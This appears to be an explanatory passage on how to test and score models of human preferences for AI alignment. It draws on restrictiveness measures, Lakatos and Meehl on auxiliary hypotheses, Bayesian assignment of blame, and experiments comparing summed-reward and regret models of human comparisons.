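All these numbers depend on the behaviour the researcher invents. In the 2020 version, Fudenberg and colleagues made the random draws slightly uneven in 100 different ways, and the restrictiveness of prospect theory ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. With gambles that had three possible prizes instead of two, it was 0.50. In later work that used a continuous range of gambles and smoother invented valuations, it was 0.12. Prospect theory is flexible under all of these choices, but a difference of 0.1 between two theories means little if they were measured in different ways.

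The conditions on conceivable behaviour also determine which claims count as part of the theory. Fudenberg and colleagues required invented valuations to respect dominance, so prospect theory got no credit for implying it. Einsiedler dropped this condition to measure how much dominance itself excludes. None of 1,000 random sets of valuations respected dominance, but nearly all were close to a set that did, and the restrictiveness of dominance was only 0.05. A claim can therefore be falsified by almost any exact data and still exclude very little if the researcher tolerates small errors.

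Completeness depends on the baseline. Disappointment aversion is 27% complete if the baseline is the expected value and 63% if it is the midpoint of the prizes, with almost the same prediction errors. The choice of baseline doesn't affect which of two theories scores higher on the same data, so rankings are safer to rely on than scores.

### Scoring a model of values

The person who goes out or stays in on working weeks and holidays is a convenient test case because the calculation needs no simulation. The data are the four frequencies of going out on rested and tired evenings in each environment. With one fixed reward function and the same noise level λ throughout, working weeks must change the log-odds of going out by the same amount whether the person is rested or tired.

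The researcher first chooses the reference behaviour. Suppose she draws each of the four log-odds independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. She measures distance by squared differences in log-odds and uses coin tossing as the baseline. The reference behaviour varies equally in four independent directions, and the model can match it in three. A quarter of the baseline's error remains, so the restrictiveness is 0.25. With data from working weeks alone, the restrictiveness would be zero.

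She then decides how much the noise may differ between the two environments, and finally scores the model on the person's behaviour. Suppose that on holiday the person goes out on 90% of rested evenings and 50% of tired ones, and that in working weeks they go out on 75% of rested evenings and 50% of tired ones.

| Noise in the two environments | Restrictiveness, any behaviour | Restrictiveness, goes out more when rested | Completeness |
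|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.25 | 0.09 | 95% |
| Differs by a factor of at most 1.25 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 98% |
| Differs by any factor | 0.05 | 0 | 100% |

Letting the noise differ freely raises completeness by five percentage points but reduces restrictiveness by four fifths. In the third column, the researcher assumes from the start that, in both environments, the person goes out more often when rested. The loosest model then excludes nothing, because that assumption was its only remaining prediction.

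Allowing larger biases similarly reduces restrictiveness. Suppose the noise is fixed, but the person may misjudge how much a late night affects them when they are already tired compared with when they are rested. If the effects they expect in the two cases can differ by a factor of at most 1.25, the restrictiveness for any behaviour is again 0.21. It falls to 0.05 if the effects can differ by any factor but must have the same sign, and to zero if the researcher allows any beliefs.

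The strictest model is 95% complete even though enough data would refute it. Completeness measures how closely a theory predicts behaviour, so it can't replace a test of whether the theory is true. The 95% is also less impressive because the same model is 75% complete on invented behaviour.

Einsiedler's method would also draw the noise and the biases from earlier estimates. The reward function is harder to set this way, because it is what the researcher wants to learn, and no literature lists the plausible rewards for a particular person's evenings. The researcher could estimate the reward from holidays and some of the working evenings, using noise and bias parameters from other studies, and then score the predictions for the remaining evenings.

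For the Bradley–Terry model, the same calculation gives a restrictiveness of $1 - 2/n$ if people compare every pair of $n$ responses and the log-odds of all pairs vary independently and equally. That is 0 for two responses, 0.33 for three and 0.96 for fifty. The figure for fifty is high because, with independent log-odds, almost every invented data set is full of cycles that few developers would expect. In general, the restrictiveness of Bradley–Terry on this scale is the share of the variation in the reference behaviour that is cyclic. A developer who thinks that at most 10% of that variation could plausibly be cyclic will get a figure of at most 0.10.

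### Scoring a trained predictor

These calculations concern only the choice rule, while a reward model also includes a neural network and a training procedure. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) extends restrictiveness to whole procedures of this kind. The researcher invents a rule of behaviour, generates noiseless examples from it, runs the procedure on them and measures how far the resulting predictions are from the rule.

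One of their applications uses close relatives of the Bradley–Terry model. Shoppers choose one of 24 breakfast cereals or buy none, and the simplest model is Boltzmann rationality with a utility that depends on price, sugar content and whether the cereal goes mushy. On invented markets, its restrictiveness for market shares was 0.18. A mixed version, in which shoppers weigh these features differently, scored 0.14, so it fitted the invented shares better. But it did worse on how demand for one cereal would respond to another's price, scoring 0.42 against the simplest model's 0.27. Fudenberg and colleagues had fitted all the models to shares alone. The model that fitted choices better therefore did not better capture the preferences that determine how shoppers would react to a change.

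They also compared two ways of using the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 to predict the Zurich valuations. In one, it wrote a prediction program without running code, and in the other it could test its programs first. Both were 99% complete on the real data. On 100 invented valuations, the restrictiveness was 0.33 without code execution and 0.03 with it.

The higher figure does not necessarily mean that the first procedure contained more knowledge about people. Without running code, the model mostly chose equations from the family that includes prospect theory, which limit what its programs can fit. But only 36 of the 100 programs used all the data to estimate their parameters, so some of the misfit came from poor estimation. A developer could apply the method to a reward model by inventing preferences, using them to label pairs of responses, and training the network as usual. She would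 have to repeat this with larger and larger sets of comparisons, because error that keeps shrinking as the data grow reflects slow learning rather than a restriction on what people might prefer.

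## Deciding which assumption to blame for a failed prediction

The more behaviour a theory excludes, the more likely one of its predictions is to fail eventually. As Duhem pointed out, a failed prediction shows only that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false. Researchers therefore need a way to decide which assumption to give up, and a way to tell later whether they chose well.

### The planet nobody could find

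Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that philosophers should judge a series of theories instead of a single one. Researchers in the same tradition share a hard core of claims that they refuse to give up when a prediction fails. They surround this core with a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they are willing to change. For Newton's followers, the hard core was the laws of motion and gravitation, and the belt included assumptions about the number of planets and how the atmosphere bends light.

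Lakatos illustrated this with an imaginary planet that strays from its Newtonian path. An astronomer suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on it. When telescopes find nothing, he says the unseen planet is too small and asks for a larger telescope. When that finds nothing either, he suggests that a cloud of dust hides the planet. When a satellite fails to detect the cloud, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Each suggestion protects Newton's laws, but each could also have been confirmed, and scientists would then have celebrated a victory for Newton.

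Lakatos called a revision progressive if it predicts something new and researchers then find at least some of what it predicted. He called a series of revisions degenerating if it only accommodates known failures. Popper's rule for auxiliary hypotheses requires only that a revision make the theory more testable. The hypotheses that Neptune and Vulcan existed both met that condition, but astronomers found only Neptune.

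Lakatos's standard is hard to apply because a research programme can take a long time to succeed. In 1815 William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight is about 35.5, and for decades Prout's supporters blamed impure samples. Chemists later discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes with weights close to 35 and 37, so the supporters had been roughly right to blame the samples. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, the standard never requires anyone to abandon a theory. Lakatos accepted that someone may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, as long as they admit its poor record.

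In a model of human values, the hard core is usually the claim that people have a utility function and tend to choose what it ranks higher. Assumptions about the choice rule, the description of the options and the reliability of the answers belong to the protective belt. Adding risk aversion to quantal response equilibrium was a fairly progressive revision of the belt, because similar estimates of risk aversion also explained behaviour in other games.

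### Predictions that are too easy to pass

A theory that makes only weak predictions rarely has to be defended by blaming another assumption. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1967 that better experiments make tests harder to pass for theories in physics but easier to pass for theories in psychology. Physicists typically predict a number, so more precise measurements can reveal smaller errors. Psychologists typically predict only that one group will score higher than another. The true difference is almost never exactly zero, so a large enough study will almost always detect one, and a worthless theory has about a 50% chance of predicting its direction. In data on some 55,000 high school seniors in Minnesota, Meehl and David Lykken found that 91% of pairs of miscellaneous variables had a statistically significant relationship.

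The same contrast exists between predictions about preferences. In the earlier example, Bradley–Terry predicted that A would beat C 84.5% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the observed rate can differ from that figure by about 7 percentage points and still be consistent with the model, but with 10,000 it can differ by only about 0.7 points. A vaguer theory might predict only that A beats C more than half the time. If the true rate is 52%, a study with 100 comparisons probably won't detect a difference from 50%, while one with 10,000 will almost certainly detect it and confirm the vague theory.

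The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) admits in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and…* that he had read Meehl's paper many times without noticing this point. A commenter on the post notes that predicting only the direction of a result can still be a strong test if the opposite result was plausible.

Meehl later accepted that scientists may protect a theory by changing its auxiliary hypotheses, but only if the theory has already correctly predicted things that would otherwise have been very surprising. Newton's theory had such a record when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. A reward model has a much weaker record if it has only predicted which of two responses people prefer, on data like its training data.

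According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed an error in it, had there been one. Researchers can break Duhem's problem into smaller ones by testing each assumption separately in this way. For example, if annotators have passed a check that would probably have caught careless answers, such as a set of repeated questions, a developer can no longer plausibly blame carelessness when the Bradley–Terry model fails.

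### Dividing the blame by probability

Bayesian philosophers divide the blame with a calculation, which Jon Dorling applied to Duhem's problem in 1979. Suppose a developer is 80% sure that Bradley–Terry describes attentive answers and, independently, 60% sure that her annotators are attentive. Then a prediction fails that could not have failed if both assumptions were true. Three possibilities remain:

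- The rule is right and the annotators are careless: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.
- The rule is wrong and the annotators are attentive: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.
- The rule is wrong and the annotators are careless: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

If the failure was equally probable in all three cases, the developer divides the probability of each case by the sum of the three, 0.52. The probability that the rule is right falls to 0.32/0.52, or 62%, and the probability that the annotators are attentive falls to 23%. Most of the blame goes to the assumption that was less probable beforehand.

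| Situation | Rule is right: before, after | Annotators are attentive: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| All three explanations predict the failure equally well | 80%, 62% | 60%, 23% |
| The failure has a probability of 50% if the rule is wrong, but 10% if only the annotators are at fault | 80%, 24% | 60%, 45% |
| As in the first row, but an earlier check made the developer 95% sure of the annotators | 80%, 17% | 95%, 79% |

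Blame also depends on how well each explanation predicts the particular failure, as the second row shows. Dorling used this to explain why nineteenth-century astronomers kept Newton's theory when the Moon's motion seemed to contradict it. He gave the theory a prior probability of 0.9, and gave 0.6 to the assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter. He also supposed that the observed motion was very improbable if Newton was wrong and friction didn't matter. The observation then lowers the assumption's probability to 0.003 but hardly changes the theory's.

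Mayo objects that such calculations can justify almost any verdict, since someone who starts with different probabilities will blame a different assumption. The developer also has to estimate how probable the failure would be if Bradley–Terry were wrong, which may depend on rules nobody has thought of yet. These are good reasons not to treat the result as objective. But the third row suggests that the two approaches are compatible. A severe test of the annotators gives everyone a reason to be more confident in them, and the same failure is then strong evidence against the rule.

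### A dispute about memory

In memory research, auxiliary assumptions reversed the outcome of a well-known test. In the test, people briefly see several coloured squares, then after a short delay see one square and say whether its colour has changed. According to the all-or-none theory, memory has a few slots, so people either remember a square perfectly or guess. According to the continuous resource theory, every square leaves some trace, which is weaker when there are more squares.

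To compare the theories, researchers vary how often the colour really changes, which makes people more or less willing to answer "change". They then plot the share of real changes that people report against the share of false alarms. The all-or-none theory implies a straight line and the resource theory a curve. In 2008 Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues found that the all-or-none theory fitted better, and many researchers still measure memory capacity with a formula that assumes that theory. Most other kinds of experiment contradicted the 2008 result.

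Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Zooming in on what counts as core and auxiliary*, reanalysed Rouder's data and three later experiments by Chris Donkin and colleagues. They distinguished the core question, whether memory is all-or-none or graded, from several kinds of auxiliary assumption.

| Kind of assumption | Example | Who can drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to one theory | The strength of memory traces follows a bell curve | Supporters of the resource theory |
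| Common to both theories | People are equally willing to answer "change" however many squares they saw | Supporters of either theory |
| Practical | The data and the scoring method can tell the theories apart | Anyone who improves the experiment or the analysis |

They tested the practical assumption by simulation. They generated artificial data from each theory, using parameter values estimated from the real participants, and checked whether the usual scores identified the right theory. For data like Rouder's, BIC identified the all-or-none theory 97% of the time when it was true, but the resource theory only 26% of the time. BIC would usually have favoured the all-or-none theory whichever was true, because the version of the resource theory that Rouder's group tested had more parameters than the all-or-none theory.

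Robinson and colleagues then dropped the assumption that people are always equally willing to answer "change". They built versions of both theories with and without it, and compared versions that had the same number of parameters. The two theories now fitted Rouder's data equally well, as they did in Donkin's replication with 97 people. Both experiments used only three rates of change, and the results probably fell in a range where the curve is almost straight. In Donkin's second experiment, which used five rates and 2,400 trials for each of 20 people, two versions of the resource theory fitted better than their all-or-none counterparts, and no all-or-none version fitted better than its resource counterpart.

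The conclusion for experiments with varying numbers of squares depends on only 20 people. But Robinson and colleagues had good reason to rely on them, since simulations had shown that this experiment could distinguish the theories whichever was true. Donkin's group had suggested that people store whole items when they can't predict how many squares they will see, but the reanalysis made that extra hypothesis unnecessary.

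Researchers who study values could use the same method, combining each of two claims about what Nora wants with several choice rules. If they test one claim with a flexible rule and the other with a rigid one, a better fit may not be evidence about what she wants. The psychologist Veronika Zilker found a similar problem in 2022 when she simulated choices between gambles. For many gambles, researchers could distinguish expected utility from prospect theory if they assumed logit errors, but not if they assumed that people err at a fixed rate.

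Zilker concludes that the line between core and auxiliary assumptions is doubtful, because a supposedly auxiliary choice rule can matter more than the core. Robinson and colleagues reply that researchers should look for gambles that distinguish the theories under any reasonable choice rule. This is good advice when such gambles exist, but no choice could distinguish the ordinary explanation of Nora's behaviour from its negation.

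### From summed reward to regret

A revision in alignment research shows how Lakatos's test applies to a model of preferences. Researchers often ask people to compare two short clips of behaviour, such as a car driving. The standard model adds up the reward within each clip and applies Bradley–Terry to the totals. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubted that people judge clips this way. They imagined one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains damage, so the first has the higher total reward, but most people would probably prefer the second.

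They kept the reward function and the logistic rule but replaced summed reward with regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If every action has a predictable result, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward that anyone could still earn from state $s$. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

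$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1).$$

Suppose every move has a reward of −1, and one clip shows a vehicle making two moves towards a goal while the other shows it making two moves away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each half the time. The first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the vehicle has used two moves and needs two more to return to where it started. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

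To test the models, the researchers recruited 143 people online and taught them a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, with small gains for coins and small losses for roadblocks. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. The researchers chose many of the pairs because the two models made opposite predictions about them. They kept 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

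The table shows how well each model predicted answers that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each answer. The last column converts the loss back into a probability.

| Basis of the comparison | Fitted numbers | Loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 0.693 | 50.0% |
| Summed reward | 1 | 0.620 | 53.8% |
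| Regret | 1 | 0.573 | 56.4% |
| Start value, summed reward and end value, each with its own weight | 3 | 0.548 | 57.8% |

The regret model achieved 83% of the improvement over coin tossing that the model with three free weights achieved, and the summed-reward model achieved 50%. Each of these two models had only one fitted parameter, the scale of the rewards, so regret's better fit did not come from extra parameters.

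A defender of summed reward might blame careless participants. Knox and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by letting a fitted share of the answers be random, which did not improve any of the models. They had already removed 58 people for poor answers to a quiz about the game and another 35 for preferring a collision with a sheep at least once. The second rule does not obviously favour regret over summed reward, since collisions are disastrous under both models, but it removed people whose answers contradicted both. The results therefore apply to the 35% of recruits who understood the game and paid attention.

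### What the revision added

The regret model also made a new prediction. When the difference in summed reward between two clips is held fixed, people should still tend to prefer the clip that improves the vehicle's position more. Under the standard model, position should then make no difference. The researchers tested this in the two groups of comparisons with enough suitable data and found correlations of at least 0.3 between the change in position and people's preferences. The revision was therefore progressive by Lakatos's standard, at least for this game.

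The regret model is still false in detail. It requires the weights on the start value, the summed reward and the end value to be in the ratio −1 : 1 : 1. The fitted ratio was −0.53 : 1 : 0.94, so participants took the starting position into account only about half as much as the model requires. The model predicts that two clips of perfect driving are equally attractive wherever they start, but the fitted weights imply that people prefer the one that starts in a better position.

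The experiment could separate the models only because the researchers had taught participants the reward function. When the reward function is unknown, as it is in ordinary use, the standard model can fit everything that the regret model can. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that both models add up one number for each move. In the standard model, this number is a reward and can take any value. In the regret model, it is the negative of the move's shortfall from the best available move, so the best move in every state must score 0.

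With 10 states and 4 moves in each, the standard model has 39 numbers that affect comparisons between clips of equal length, and the regret model has 30, so the revised model has less freedom to fit the data. But the revision added the assumption that people can recognize good moves, which is less plausible in tasks they don't understand.

This also explains why the standard model often works well although it describes people poorly. If people's answers depend on regret, a developer who assumes they depend on summed reward will learn the shortfalls and treat them as rewards. The 2023 paper proves that this leaves the best policies unchanged if the developer has learned the shortfalls exactly. The mistake could matter more when the environment changes. If a road closes, reaching the destination is still worth $50, but the move that used to be best may now lead to a dead end.

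Other researchers have proposed looser revisions. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) adds to each clip's summed reward a value for the state in which the clip ends. The regret model calculates this value from the reward function, whereas the 2024 model uses a separate function, which can represent mistaken beliefs about what will happen next. This is more realistic, but it gives the researcher another adjustable number for each state. To pass Lakatos's test, the 2024 model should predict something that the regret model does not, such as how preferences change when people receive new information about the road ahead. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between summed reward and regret, on the grounds that annotators may not know enough about a task to judge regret.

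### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants the rewards of the delivery game and then tried to make their comparisons follow either summed reward or regret.

| Method | Participants per group | Answers moved towards summed reward? | Answers moved towards regret? |
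|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's summed reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

In the last row, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about better immediate outcomes or one about better decision-making.

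When the training for regret did not carry over to a new game, the researchers blamed fatigue. They had some independent evidence for this, because people who had learned to calculate regret reported more difficulty concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards. But the untrained group's answers already fitted regret fairly well, so training had less room to improve the fit.

Such training may be useful, but if trained people's answers fit the regret model, this may show only that they followed instructions. A good fit is evidence about how people judge behaviour if they have had no training, so a developer who wants to test the model needs an untrained group. Rewording the question can also change how people turn the same information about rewards into answers, which casts doubt on an invariance assumption.

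People who learned to follow summed reward in the delivery game gave answers that fitted the summed-reward model much better, but the reward functions that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues inferred from those answers performed comparatively poorly. They attribute this to a failure of identification. For example, adding the same amount to the reward for every move does not affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can change whether the best policy is to finish quickly or to keep driving forever.

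### Theories and languages for building them

Some researchers think it is a mistake even to ask whether the hard core can be refuted. The dispute is clearest in psychology, where Bayesian models describe people as combining prior beliefs with new evidence and choosing the action with the best expected result. In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that modellers can adjust the prior beliefs, the interpretation of the evidence and the utility function in so many ways that the models become unfalsifiable. They added that these models rarely predict behaviour better than simpler ones. In *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, Mangalam (2025) makes a similar complaint about neuroscience, where researchers often fit the priors after seeing the data and can rarely observe them directly.

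A small example shows how the parts can compensate for one another. Suppose a person takes an umbrella whenever

$$\text{prior odds of rain} \times \text{strength of the forecast} \times \frac{\text{cost of getting wet}}{\text{cost of carrying an umbrella}} > 1.$$

Someone who thinks the prior odds of rain are 1 to 4 and minds getting wet 8 times as much as carrying an umbrella will make the same umbrella choices as someone who thinks the odds are even and minds getting wet twice as much as carrying one. In both cases, the prior odds times how many times worse it is to get wet equals 2. An observer can't tell from these choices whether the two people differ in what they believe or in what they want.

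The model is still falsifiable if the person's prior odds and dislike of each bad outcome stay the same from day to day. A person who makes no errors should then never take an umbrella after a weak forecast of rain and leave it at home after a stronger one. But if the researcher may choose new prior odds and dislikes for each day, the model can fit any pattern of choices. A researcher could measure the beliefs separately by also asking the person to bet on the weather.

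Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis by distinguishing particular Bayesian models, which data can refute, from the Bayesian framework, which is a set of tools for building models. They argued that researchers should judge a framework by how fruitful it is compared with its alternatives. The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa and his co-authors make a similar distinction in economics between a theory, whose mathematical terms refer to specified things in the world, and a conceptual framework, which leaves open what the terms refer to. Gilboa and three colleagues also argued in 2014 that economists often use models as analogies, which can help someone think about a problem without stating a general rule that data should confirm.

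Expected utility is a framework when researchers leave the description of the options open, as in the last-apple example, and becomes a theory once they specify that description and a choice rule.

This is a reasonable defence of using a framework, but if no data could count against the framework, a good fit isn't evidence for it. Someone who defends expected utility as a language can't also cite its successful fits as evidence that people have utility functions. Mangalam accuses supporters of the Bayesian brain of switching between treating it as a claim about how the brain works and treating it as a useful metaphor. The switch is easy to make, though the accusation is deliberately sharp and doesn't apply to every researcher.

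In alignment, a developer who writes down Nora's values as a reward function has so far only chosen a formal language for describing them. If the developer then builds a system that moves her salary into savings because the function favours saving, the system relies on a specific claim about Nora, and it should be possible to test that claim and find it false.

### Models that everyone knows are false

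Gelman recommends building the best model available, checking where it fails, and using the failures to build a better one, rather than choosing whether to accept or reject a theory. Models in social science, including prospect theory, are gross oversimplifications that nobody expects to match reality exactly. Enough data will therefore refute any of them, and the refutation alone is not very informative. When a reader asked why psychologists should not test precise models as physicists do, Gelman replied that too many things are going on in a person's head for such models to work.

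This advice suits models of human values, which are all at least slightly false. It also fits Lakatos's approach, as Gelman notes, because both judge a sequence of models over time. But researchers still need predictions that could fail, because repairing every misfit with a new parameter also produces a sequence of better-fitting models.

A developer also has to decide whether a model is accurate enough for its intended use. The regret model's mistake about starting positions may not matter when a delivery van's clips all begin on the same street, but it could matter a great deal if annotators compare clips from easy and dangerous roads, because the developer might interpret a preference for an easy start as a judgment about good driving.
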